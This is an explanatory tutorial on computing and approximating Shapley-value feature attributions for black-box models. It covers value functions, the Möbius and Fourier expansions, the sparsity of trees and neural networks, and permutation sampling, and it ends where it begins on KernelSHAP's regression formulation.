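# Approximating Shapley values of large black-box models with few queries

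## What a Shapley value is and why it is expensive

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players form teams and every possible team earns some payoff. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain predictions. They treat the features of an input (such as the words of a review, the patches of an image or the columns of a patient's record) as the players and the model's output as the payoff, so each feature's Shapley value is its share of the output. The best-known version is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

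The definition doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so black-box access, which only allows choosing inputs and reading outputs, is enough. Customers of a commercial language model have this kind of access. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, explained answers from GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, without access to its weights.

Shapley values are meant to measure how much each feature contributed to one particular output. Deleting one feature at a time and measuring the change in output fails when the features' effects depend on each other. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", deleting either word may change nothing, even though the two words together determine the output. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where masking "never" flips a sentiment model's output from positive to negative. The effect of "never"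 depends on whether "fails" is still there. A fair measure of a feature's contribution therefore has to account for its effect when combined with many different subsets of the other features.

### Coalitions, queries and absent features

For an input with n features, a coalition S is the set of features that are kept while the rest are absent. The value function f(S) is the model's output for that coalition, and a query is one evaluation of f(S). *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The sequel truly elevated the original". The coalition {1, 2, 5, 6} keeps "The sequel" and "the original" and replaces the two middle words with a mask token, a placeholder symbol.

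The output has to be a single number. For a classifier, it can be the score of one class. For generated text, Kang and colleagues take the model's answer to the full prompt and measure the probability that the model assigns to that answer when given the masked prompt.

Most models cannot run on an input with missing values, so each absent feature must be given a value. There are four common ways to choose it.

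A mask token is the usual baseline for text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that zeros or averages feed the model artificial information, such as uniform grey or black dots in an image, and that a mask token avoids this. That seems a little generous to the mask token, since a sentence with a placeholder is also unusual text.

A fixed baseline replaces each absent feature with its value in some reference input z, so that f(S) = model(x_S, z_rest), where x_S are the kept values. Each query needs only one model run, but the resulting Shapley values depend on the choice of z. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use a linear model with gender as an input to explain a prediction for a man against a baseline of all zeros. Gender receives a value of 0 if male is coded as 0, but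 −10 if male is coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model.

Averaging over background data avoids dependence on one reference input. The absent features take their values from rows of a dataset, and f(S) is the mean output over those rows. The resulting values are called marginal or interventional Shapley values. Each query then requires many model runs. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 background rows per query for its tabular models.

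Conditional averaging draws values for the absent features only from data that agree with the kept ones. If a patient's weight is in the coalition, the body mass index drawn must be plausible for that weight. The model's inputs are then realistic, but the conditional distributions are hard to estimate because few rows of a dataset match a given patient on many measurements at once. In practice, researchers fit an extra model to estimate these distributions.

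These choices produce different functions f, and hence different Shapley values for the same model and input. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a small example. A model takes inputs x and y but ignores x and outputs y². In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. The row to explain is a very rare one with x = 5 and y = 5, for which the output is 25.

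With background averaging, y receives the whole difference of 22.5 and x receives nothing. With conditional averaging, x = 5 alone identifies the rare row, so knowing either feature raises the expected output to 25. Each feature therefore receives 11.25, even though the model does not use x. Similarly, in a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of the ten variables in a real dataset, conditional averaging assigned non-zero values to the seven unused ones.

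Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety undermines the claim that the Shapley value is the unique fair attribution. Chen and colleagues are less concerned and see two separate questions. One is about the function the model computes. The other, which conditional averaging addresses, is about the information the model's output carries, and it can reveal that a model relies on a protected attribute through correlated features. Both points hold. Someone must choose f before estimation starts, and more queries cannot correct for an f that doesn't fit the question.

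### The formula, and a game with three features

Suppose that the features arrive one by one in a random order, and that each is credited with the change in f at the moment of its arrival. The Shapley value φ_i is the average credit of feature i over all n! orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same set S comes before i gives the usual formula:

φ_i = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

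The factorials count the |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and the (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. The weights of all coalitions of each size sum to 1/n. A feature's average contribution to nearly empty coalitions of a given size therefore counts as much as its average contribution to half-full ones, although there are far more half-full coalitions.

The case for this formula over any other average rests on four properties, or axioms:

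- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the values sum to f(all features) − f(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect in every coalition receive the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes f receives zero.
- Linearity: if f is the sum of two value functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values under the two.

No other rule satisfies all four properties. *Shapley value*, Sobolev's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives the three axioms that Shapley himself used. His efficiency axiom includes the dummy rule. It says that any group of players that decides the payoff by itself must share exactly that group's payoff. If feature i never matters, the full set and the full set without i are both such groups and have equal payoffs, so the value of i must be zero. All of these properties concern f and not the model behind it, so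 the unused x above could receive 11.25 without violating any of them.

A game with three features is small enough to work by hand. Let f(∅) = 0, f({1}) = 2, f({2}) = f({3}) = 0, f({1,2}) = 6, f({1,3}) = 2, f({2,3}) = 0 and f({1,2,3}) = 12. Feature 1 has some effect alone, feature 2 has none without feature 1, and feature 3 has none until both others are present. There are six orders of arrival:

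| Order | Credit to 1 | Credit to 2 | Credit to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 |

So φ = (6, 4, 2), which sums to 12, as completeness requires. In the order 2, 1, 3, for example, feature 2 comes first and adds nothing, feature 1 raises the output from 0 to 6, and feature 3 raises it from 6 to 12. A single feature's credit varies a lot between orders (feature 2's ranges from 0 to 10), so estimates from a small sample of orders are unreliable.

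### What exact computation costs

Three features have eight coalitions, and n features have 2^n. For a black box with no known structure there is no way round querying every one of them. Each f(S) enters the formula with a non-zero weight, so if a single coalition is missing, a different value there would have given different Shapley values, and the queries already made cannot settle which are right. At one millisecond per query, which is quick for a large model, the bill for one input runs as follows:

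| Features | Coalitions | Time at 1 ms per query |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 12 days |
| 60 | about 10^18 | 37 million years |

The film reviews on which Butler and colleagues tested their method have between 256 and 512 words.

Knowing a model's internals helps compute exact Shapley values only for some kinds of model. TreeSHAP uses the branches of decision trees to compute exact values quickly. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that polynomial time is enough for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles used for regression, provided that f uses a fixed baseline or background averaging. With conditional averaging over an empirical dataset, the same problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.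 For neural networks, the paper proves hardness results even with a fixed baseline, the simplest choice, so access to a network's weights would not, in general, make its exact Shapley values easy to compute.

The total number of model runs is the number of coalitions times the number of runs per query times the number of inputs to explain. Even with 16 features, 50 background rows and a thousand inputs, the total is about 3.3 billion.

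In biology, both the number of model runs needed for each f(S) and the number of inputs to explain can be large. *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues, 2024) defines f(S) for a DNA sequence as the average over every possible filling of the absent positions. With four letters and k absent positions, that takes 4^k model runs, or more than a million for k = 10. Biologists also usually look for patterns that recur across thousands of sequences, so explaining one sequence is seldom enough.

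Approximating Shapley values takes less computation than calculating them exactly, but it can still be slow. In 2024 Tsui and colleagues used KernelSHAP, an estimator that samples coalitions and fits a regression to the results, to explain the predictions of TIGER, a model of how well guide RNAs work. Explaining 1,038 sequences took about a day on one workstation graphics card. They also wanted to measure interactions, where the effect of a group of features differs from the sum of the effects of its parts. They projected that computing interactions among up to three positions would take over 81 days with the estimator then available.

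### Two yardsticks for an estimate

Exact values are infeasible to compute, so in practice what matters is how close an estimate comes with a given number m of queries. Researchers measure this closeness in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The mean squared error of estimated Shapley values φ̂_i is (1/n) Σ (φ̂_i − φ_i)², where φ_i are the true values. Computing it requires those true values. Fumagalli and colleagues obtained them by brute force for reviews of 14 tokens (16,384 coalitions) and images of 16 patches (65,536 coalitions), and by TreeSHAP for tabular models with up to 101 features. Nobody can compute this error for a language model applied to a 300-word review. The error also depends on the units of f. Multiplying the output by 10 multiplies the error by 100, so raw errors from different models are not comparable.

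Faithfulness, written R², asks something else. It applies to a surrogate f̂, a simpler function that stands in for f, and measures how well f̂ predicts the model's output on masked inputs:

R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the mean of f, and both sums run over all coalitions. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always predicts the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. In practice, researchers estimate these sums from a random sample of masks. Butler and colleagues used 1,000 masks per input, and Kang and colleagues used 10,000. Computing R² doesn't require the true Shapley values, so it works for inputs of any length.

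A good score on one measure does not imply a good score on the other, as the three-feature game shows. Its exact Shapley values can be used as a surrogate that predicts f̂(S) by adding up the values of the features in S. Their mean squared error as Shapley estimates is zero because they are exact. But the surrogate predicts 6 for feature 1 alone, where the game's value is 2, and 6 for features 2 and 3 together, where the game's value is 0. Its R² is about 0.03, barely better than always predicting the mean. The additive surrogate that best fits the game's eight values has weights 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5 and a constant of −2.5. Its R² is 0.70, but its weights differ from the Shapley values for every feature. Butler and colleagues cite earlier tests on language models in which SHAP also fit poorly, with an R² below zero.

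Much of the gap on long inputs arises because random masks and the Shapley formula weight coalition sizes differently. Random masks keep about half the features, and with 100 features nearly all of them keep between 35 and 65. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, including the nearly empty and nearly full coalitions that random masks almost never produce. A surrogate can be badly wrong on those coalitions, and so give poor Shapley values, with little effect on its R² on random masks.

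## How Shapley values are built from interactions

The Shapley formula sums over coalitions, but Shapley values can also be calculated by writing f as a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which depends on a single group of features. Any f can be written this way. The Shapley values of each simple function follow from the axioms in a few lines, and by linearity, their weighted sum gives the Shapley values of f. If only a few of the weights matter, this sum needs only a few terms.

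Researchers write f as a weighted sum of simple functions, using either the Möbius basis or the Fourier basis. Both bases represent every f exactly, with one weight for each of the 2^n groups of features.

### Equal shares of a joint effect

In the Möbius basis, the function for a group T is 1 when all of T is kept and 0 otherwise. Every f has exactly one expansion in these functions:

f(S) = Σ a(T) over all T contained in S

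The Möbius coefficient a(T) is the part of f(T) that the smaller groups inside T don't account for. It is easiest to compute starting with the smallest groups. In the three-feature game, feature 1 alone gives an output of 2, so a({1}) = 2. Features 1 and 2 together give 6, and feature 1 accounts for 2 of that, so a({1,2}) = 4. All three features give 12, and the smaller groups account for 2 + 4 = 6 of that, so a({1,2,3}) = 6. The other coefficients are zero.

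Now suppose that f were just the function for one group T. Features outside T never change it, so by the dummy axiom they receive nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they receive equal amounts. The output rises from 0 with no features to 1 with all of them, so by completeness each member receives 1/|T|. Linearity extends this to any f:

φ_i = Σ a(T)/|T| over all T containing i

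Fumagalli and colleagues trace this formula to a 1963 paper by the economist John Harsanyi. In the game, the formula gives φ_1 = 2 + 4/2 + 6/3 = 6, φ_2 = 4/2 + 6/3 = 4 and φ_3 = 6/3 = 2, the same values as averaging over the six orders of arrival. Those orders also explain the equal split, because a group's joint effect appears when its last member arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last.

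Interactions can be negative. If either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough to give a review a score of 1, each word has a coefficient of 1 and the pair has a coefficient of −1. Each word's Shapley value is then 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

### The same values from parity functions

The Fourier basis replaces "all of T is kept" with a parity. Its function for T is (−1)^|S∩T|, which is 1 if the coalition S contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. The expansion and its coefficients are:

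f(S) = Σ F(T) (−1)^|S∩T| over all T

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ f(S) (−1)^|S∩T| over all S

F(∅) is therefore the mean of f over all coalitions. F({i}) is half the difference between the mean of f over coalitions without feature i and the mean over those with it, so a feature that tends to raise the output has a negative coefficient.

The axioms again give the Shapley values of a single function. Features outside T receive nothing and members of T receive equal amounts. What differs is the total. With no features kept, the parity function is 1. With all features kept, it is −1 if |T| is odd and 1 if |T| is even. The total to share is −2 for an odd-sized group and 0 for an even-sized one, so:

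φ_i = −2 Σ F(T)/|T| over all odd-sized T containing i

Kang and colleagues reach the same formula by a longer route, by converting the Möbius formula and evaluating a binomial sum. These are the coefficients of the game in both bases:

| Group T | a(T) | F(T) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 2.75 |
| {1} | 2 | −2.75 |
| {2} | 0 | −1.75 |
| {3} | 0 | −0.75 |
| {1,2} | 4 | 1.75 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0.75 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 0.75 |
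| {1,2,3} | 6 | −0.75 |

Feature 1 belongs to two odd-sized groups, {1} and {1,2,3}, so φ_1 = −2 × (−2.75 − 0.75/3) = 6. Likewise, φ_2 = −2 × (−1.75 − 0.25) = 4 and φ_3 = −2 × (−0.75 − 0.25) = 2.

It may look odd that the pair {1,2} contributes to the Shapley values in one basis and not in the other. The reason is that the Möbius function for a pair is itself a mixture of parity functions, including those of the two single features. Part of what the Möbius basis counts as a joint effect of 1 and 2 therefore appears in F({1}) and F({2}). Two formulas convert between the bases:

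a(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(R) over all R containing T

F(T) = (−1)^|T| Σ a(R)/2^|R| over all R containing T

So if one expansion has no terms above some order, neither does the other, but the number of non-zero terms can differ a lot. The game needs three Möbius coefficients and eight Fourier coefficients, while a parity function on ten features needs one Fourier coefficient and 1,024 Möbius coefficients. Anyone who calls a model sparse therefore has to say in which basis.

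### Only the odd part of f matters

Since even-sized groups drop out of the Fourier formula, half of the 2^n coefficients have no effect on any Shapley value. This has a simple meaning in terms of f itself. Write S^c for the complement of S, the features that S leaves out. Every f splits into an odd part, which changes sign when S is swapped for S^c, and an even part, which stays the same:

f_odd(S) = [f(S) − f(S^c)]/2

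f_even(S) = [f(S) + f(S^c)]/2

Odd-sized groups make up the odd part and even-sized groups make up the even part. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove without the Fourier basis that the even part has Shapley values of zero. In the Shapley formula, a coalition S that contains i has a positive weight and its complement has a negative weight of exactly the same size. Grouping the two together gives:

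φ_i = Σ over all S containing i of [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] × [ f(S) − f(S^c) ]

For feature 1 of the game, the four differences are 2 − 0 for {1} against {2,3}, 6 − 0 for {1,2} against {3}, 2 − 0 for {1,3} against {2}, and 12 − 0 for {1,2,3} against the empty set. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the weighted sum is again 6.

A feature's Shapley value is thus a weighted average of f(S) − f(S^c) over the coalitions S that contain the feature, so adding the same amount to f(S) and f(S^c) doesn't change it. For example, a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is kept and 0 otherwise is purely even, so both features have a Shapley value of zero. An estimator therefore only needs to learn the odd part of f, which explains why many estimators query coalitions in complementary pairs.

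### Banzhaf values and indices that report interactions

The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, differs from the Shapley value only in its weights. It is the plain average of f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) over all 2^(n−1) coalitions without i, so most of its weight falls on coalitions with about half the players. In the Fourier basis it is −2F({i}), the first term of the Shapley formula. For the game, the Banzhaf values are 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5, which are also the weights of the best-fitting additive surrogate.

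The Banzhaf values sum to 10.5 rather than 12, so they lack completeness. In the Möbius basis, the Shapley value gives each member of a group T a share 1/|T| of the group's joint effect, while the Banzhaf value gives each member 1/2^(|T|−1). These shares are equal for pairs, but under the Banzhaf value the three members of a triple together receive only three quarters of its effect, and the members of a group of ten receive about 2%. The shares shrink because the Banzhaf value averages over random coalitions that include each player with probability 1/2, and these rarely contain all the other members of a large group.

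Both rules compress everything into n numbers. Interaction indices also report values for groups, up to a chosen order. The Shapley-Taylor index leaves the Möbius coefficients below that order as they are. It divides the effect of every larger group equally among its subgroups of the chosen order. Faith-Shap instead fits the best surrogate of the chosen order, giving heavy weight to nearly empty and nearly full coalitions as the Shapley value does. Applied to the game, they give:

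| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,2 | 1,3 | 2,3 | 1,2,3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Shapley | 6 | 4 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Banzhaf | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | – | – | – | – |

Every row except the last sums to 12. Feature 2's individual score is 4, 0 or −1 depending on the index, even though every index uses the same values of f. The −1 arises because Faith-Shap approximates a three-way effect with pairwise terms, which overshoot when only two features are present. The negative single-feature terms compensate for this, so the −1 doesn't mean that feature 2 ever lowers the output.

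The Banzhaf value extends to groups of features as (−2)^|T| F(T). For the pair {1,2} it is 4 × 1.75 = 7, the average of the pair's joint effect without feature 3 (4) and with it (10). The conversion table of Butler and colleagues lists −2F(T) for this index, which is right only for single features and would give −3.5 here.

Reporting interactions can make an explanation much more faithful. On film reviews of 8 to 15 words, Kang and colleagues measured an average R² of 0.62 for SHAP, and of 0.93, 0.98 and 1.00 for Faith-Shap at orders 2, 3 and 4. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, second-order Faith-Shap had an R² of −19 on inputs of 8 to 15 sentences. Faith-Banzhaf, which fits a surrogate of the same order but weights all coalitions equally, scored 0.63. Much of that gap probably comes from the weighting, since R² mostly tests coalitions with about half the sentences.

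The larger problem is the number of groups, because a value must be computed for each one. With n features there are on the order of n^d groups of size d. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues could run fourth-order indices only on inputs of up to 15 features, third-order ones up to 31 and second-order ones up to 63. On their two question-answering tasks, the Shapley-Taylor index did not finish within thirty minutes.

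### Noise in the two bases

A method that avoids listing every group has to find the few large coefficients from imperfect values of f. Some of the error is random noise, for instance from averaging over a small sample of background rows. Even when the model is deterministic, the thousands of small coefficients that a sparse surrogate ignores act like noise in the estimates of the large ones.

Parity functions are orthonormal, which means that, averaged over all coalitions, the product of two different parity functions is 0 and the square of each is 1. The mean of f(S)² therefore equals the sum of all F(T)², so a small mean squared change in f produces an equally small total squared change in its Fourier coefficients. This rule does not hold for Möbius functions, which overlap heavily. For example, whenever the function for {1,2,3} is 1, so is the function for {1,2}.

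Suppose each f(S) carries independent noise with variance σ². A Fourier coefficient averages all 2^n values, so its noise variance is σ²/2^n. A Möbius coefficient adds and subtracts the values of f on the 2^|T| subsets of T without averaging, so its noise variance is 2^|T| σ². The expected squared error summed over all groups is σ² in the Fourier basis and 3^n σ² in the Möbius basis. With ten features and noise of standard deviation 0.01, these totals are 0.0001 and about 5.9. The Möbius coefficient of the full group would have a standard deviation of 0.32 from noise alone, so an algorithm could easily mistake that noise for a real interaction.

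This matters when searching for large coefficients, but not when every coalition has been queried, because both formulas then give the same Shapley values, with the same error from noise. For the group T of all features, a(T) = (−2)^n F(T), so the conversion magnifies signal and noise equally and the relative error of that Möbius coefficient stays the same. For the other groups, large errors from high orders obscure real low-order effects.

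Kang and colleagues report that their earlier algorithm, which searched for a sparse Möbius expansion directly, fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise. Its successor, SPEX, searches in the Fourier basis and then converts the result to Möbius coefficients. Kang and colleagues also found that a penalised regression on parity functions usually predicts masked outputs better than the Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf regressions, which use Möbius functions. Parity and Möbius functions up to a given order span the same space, so for equally weighted fits any such advantage must come from how the penalty acts on the coefficients.

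### What a dropped coefficient costs

A sparse surrogate keeps some coefficients and sets the rest to zero. By the Shapley formula, omitting F(T) shifts the Shapley value of each member of T by 2|F(T)|/|T| if T has an odd number of members, and shifts no Shapley values if the number is even. But every omitted coefficient lowers R² in proportion to its square, whatever the size of T.

In the game, dropping all three pairwise interactions lowers R² from 1 to 0.74 but leaves the Shapley values exact. Dropping only the three-way interaction lowers R² to 0.96 but reduces each Shapley value by 0.5, to the feature's Banzhaf value. In the Möbius basis, dropping the three-way interaction would reduce each Shapley value by 2.

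The individual dropped coefficients of a large model are unknown, so a bound has to use their total size. In *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, Morales (2025) proves such a bound for models whose features take a finite number of values. Morales expands the model over its inputs rather than over coalitions, assuming that features are independent and that f averages over the absent ones. The expansion is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a function Ψ_k of a few features, chosen so that Ψ_k averages to zero over any one of those features.

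That last property does most of the work. If any feature of a term is absent, averaging over it wipes the term out. If all its features are kept, the term takes its value at the input x*. Each term therefore behaves like a Möbius function of the coalition, and its d_k features share its value equally. Even-sized groups count here, unlike in the Fourier expansion over coalitions. With K as the set of terms kept, the error for feature i satisfies:

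|φ_i − φ̂_i| ≤ √( Σ (Ψ_k(x*)/d_k)² ) × ‖r‖

The sum runs over the dropped terms (those outside K) that involve feature i. ‖r‖ is the root-mean-square difference between the model and its truncated version over all inputs. A good approximation of the model therefore guarantees good Shapley values, up to the first factor.

For 20 binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a model with all terms up to order 3, that factor is about 74, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 in the model only guarantees Shapley values to within 0.74. With 100 features, the factor exceeds a trillion and the bound is too loose to be useful.

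The bound is this large because an average error over all inputs reveals little about the error at any one of them. An approximation of the 20-feature model could be off by 1 at the input to be explained and perfect at the other million or so. Its root-mean-square error would be 0.001, yet each Shapley value would be off by 0.05. An error this large relative to the average requires the contributions of the dropped coefficients to add up at x* rather than cancel. If the coefficients were independent with random signs and similar sizes, the typical error in the same example would be about 0.07‖r‖, a thousand times smaller than the bound. Real models lie somewhere between these two cases, and neither figure is a substitute for measuring the error.

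Morales tested truncation on a neural network that predicts strokes from the records of 4,795 patients, keeping terms up to order 3. Within eight age groups, the average size of each feature's attribution was close to KernelSHAP's, especially from middle age on. Averages can hide errors for individual patients, so this only modestly supports stopping at order 3.

### Why decision trees have few coefficients

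This helps only if realistic functions have few important coefficients. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) proves that decision trees do, using a recursion from early-1990s work on learning theory.

Consider a tree in which each split asks whether a feature i is kept. Let L be the subtree for "absent" and R the subtree for "kept". The parity function of {i} is 1 when i is absent and −1 when it is kept, so the whole tree equals:

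[1 + (−1)^|S∩{i}|]/2 × L(S) + [1 − (−1)^|S∩{i}|]/2 × R(S)

Multiplying out gives the tree's coefficients in terms of its subtrees' coefficients. If the subtrees have coefficients L(T) and R(T) for a group T without i, the tree has coefficient (L(T) + R(T))/2 for T and (L(T) − R(T))/2 for T with i added. A leaf has one coefficient, its value, for the empty group, so an algorithm can compute the tree's coefficients by starting at the leaves and working up.

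The three-feature game is such a tree. The first split asks about feature 1 and gives 0 if it is absent. The next asks about feature 2 and gives 2 if it is absent. The last asks about feature 3 and gives 6 or 12. The recursion runs as follows:

- At the last split, the leaves 6 and 12 become 9 for ∅ and −3 for {3}.
- At the middle split, combining these with the leaf 2 gives 5.5 for ∅, −3.5 for {2}, −1.5 for {3} and 1.5 for {2,3}.
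- At the first split, the other branch is 0, so each of these numbers is halved and appears twice, the second time with feature 1 added and the sign reversed.

The result is the full Fourier column of the table above, from four leaves instead of eight coalitions.

A split gives a tree at most twice as many coefficients as its two subtrees have combined. Each extra level of depth therefore multiplies the maximum by four, so a tree of depth d has at most about 4^d coefficients, none of order above d. At depth 5 that is 1,024, regardless of the number of input features. An ensemble's coefficients are the sums of its trees' coefficients, so M trees have at most about M × 4^d.

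A tree model that splits on input values, such as age above 60, also gives a tree over coalitions when absent features take fixed baseline values. A split disappears if the input and the baseline fall on the same side of it; otherwise, the branch taken depends only on whether the feature is present. The new tree is therefore no deeper than the original. Averaging over background rows combines many such trees, which can add interaction coefficients but cannot raise the maximum interaction order.

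The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, and at depth 10 the limit is about a million coefficients per tree. A low order alone doesn't make a function very sparse either. A function of 100 features with no terms above order 3 can still have 166,751 coefficients.

### Why neural networks might favour low orders

Neural networks tend toward functions whose weight lies mostly on low-order coefficients, a tendency called spectral bias, but there is no comparable guarantee for them. Gorji and colleagues base their case on a 2019 analysis by Greg Yang and Hadi Salman of fully connected networks with binary inputs.

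Such a network with random initial weights computes a random function. As its layers become infinitely wide, that function becomes a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions determined by how strongly the outputs for any two inputs are correlated. With binary inputs, a draw is a sum of parity functions with independent random coefficients, and Yang and Salman show that the typical size of a coefficient falls as the order of its parity function rises. During training, the weights of very wide networks barely move from their starting points, and a related object, the neural tangent kernel, describes how the function changes. This kernel has the same parity functions and the same bias toward low orders.

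The ordering holds separately for odd and even orders. Coefficients of order 3 are no larger than those of order 1, and coefficients of order 5 are no larger than those of order 3, but the theorem doesn't compare order 2 with order 3. This doesn't matter for Shapley values over coalitions, which depend only on the odd orders.

A bigger gap is that the result concerns single coefficients, and the number of groups grows quickly with order. Twenty features form 20 groups of one and 15,504 groups of five. If each fifth-order coefficient were a tenth the size of a first-order one, the fifth order would still hold nearly eight times as much squared weight in total. Coefficients that shrink with order may not shrink fast enough to offset the growing number of groups.

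Morales extends the truncation bound to this setting, where it keeps its large first factor. When the coefficients are independent, the variances of the dropped terms replace ‖r‖. For a network of finite width, the bound has an extra term that measures how far the network's distribution is from its infinite-width limit.

An infinitely wide, fully connected network with binary inputs is a poor description of a language model applied to a masked review. Measurements support the tendency toward low orders less clearly for deep networks than for trees. When Fumagalli and colleagues estimated how the squared Fourier weight of their test functions is spread over orders, the tree models had almost none beyond order 5, while the small language model DistilBERT and a vision transformer had a significant share there.

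Fumagalli and colleagues compared their method, OddSHAP, which can select interactions of any order, with an estimator that treats every interaction of order 5 or higher as zero. The estimator's mean squared error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on a tree model for a breast-cancer dataset, but about 35 times OddSHAP's on DistilBERT. A fixed limit on the order is therefore reasonable for shallow trees but risky for deep networks, where a few high-order interactions may matter and the algorithm has to identify them.

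## Estimating the values of one input by sampling and regression

The most widely used estimators query f on random coalitions of one input's features and make no assumption about which interactions matter. Their estimates approach the true Shapley values for any model as the number of queries grows. The estimators differ in which coalitions they query and in how many features' estimates each query improves.

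### Averaging over random orders

The simplest method follows the definition but averages over a random sample of the n! orders. Permutation sampling takes these steps:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Query f with no features, then add the features one at a time in that order, querying f after each addition.
3. Credit each feature with the change in f at the moment of its arrival.
4. Repeat for M orders and average each feature's credits.

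Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, trace the method of sampling feature orders to a 1960 study of the US electoral college by Mann and Shapley. Each order adds the features one at a time and gives a credit for every feature. The query that ends one step also starts the next. All orders share the empty and full coalitions, so M orders of n features need at most 2 + M(n − 1) queries.

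The estimate is unbiased, so its average over all possible draws is the Shapley value. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) also lists which axioms still hold under sampling. Completeness holds exactly for any M, because the credits along each order add up to f(all features) − f(no features). A feature that never changes f receives exactly zero. Symmetry holds only on average, so two interchangeable features usually get slightly different estimates.

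To see how many orders are enough, suppose that f lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does. Each credit then lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of M independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. For draws with a range of 2 it gives:

P(|φ̂_i − φ_i| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Mε²/2²) = 2 exp(−Mε²/2)

The chance that at least one of the n estimates is off by ε or more is at most n times this. Setting 2n exp(−Mε²/2) equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for M gives:

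M = (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For 100 features, an error of at most 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this comes to about 1,660 orders, or 164,000 queries. The queries take under three minutes at one millisecond each, and nearly two days at one second each. The number of orders grows only with the logarithm of n, but each order requires about n queries. Halving the allowed error ε quadruples the total number of queries.

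An error of 0.1 can also be large compared with the values themselves. If the 100 values are all positive and sum to 1, their average is 0.01. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 is then enough to identify a few dominant features but not to rank the others. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take over 16 million queries.

In practice, far fewer orders are often enough, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for credits that jump between −1 and 1, with a variance of 1. If a model's output never falls when a feature is added, the credits along an order are non-negative and sum to at most 1. Their squares then also sum to at most 1, so the average variance of the 100 features' credits is at most 0.01. The standard error of an estimate is σ_i/√M, where σ_i is the standard deviation of feature i's credits. If every σ_i were 0.2, about 50 orders, or 5,000 queries, would meet the requirement above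 under a normal approximation.

The true σ_i is unknown, however, and an estimate from the sample can be far too low. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when all 100 features are present and 0 otherwise. Every feature has a Shapley value of 0.01, but in each order the last feature gets all the credit. After 50 orders, at least half the features have an estimated value of 0 with an estimated standard error of 0. The Hoeffding count requires many more orders, but its error guarantee holds even for this model because it doesn't depend on an estimate of σ_i.

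Neither calculation accounts for errors in f, such as those from a small sample of background rows. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) proves that if each queried value is off by at most a, the estimates can shift by up to 2a on top of the sampling error. Sampling more orders does not reduce this added error.

Mitchell and colleagues choose orders that are well spread out instead of drawing them independently. For one such method, under suitable conditions, the error falls in proportion to 1/M instead of 1/√M. In their experiments, orders chosen this way gave more accurate Shapley values for the same number of model runs.

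### Shapley values as the solution of a regression

In permutation sampling, each query affects the credits of only two features, the one just added and the one added next. The estimate also stays random after every coalition has been queried. In the three-feature game, a few orders can cover all eight coalitions, but the average still depends on which orders were sampled. KernelSHAP avoids both problems by fitting all the Shapley values at once in a regression.

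It relies on a result that Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988. Choose weights β_1, …, β_n to minimise

Σ w(|S|) × [ f(∅) + Σ β_i over i in S − f(S) ]² over all S except the empty and full coalitions,

subject to Σ β_i = f(all features) − f(∅),

where w(s) = 1/[C(n,s) × s × (n − s)] and C(n,s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The solution is exactly β_i = φ_i.

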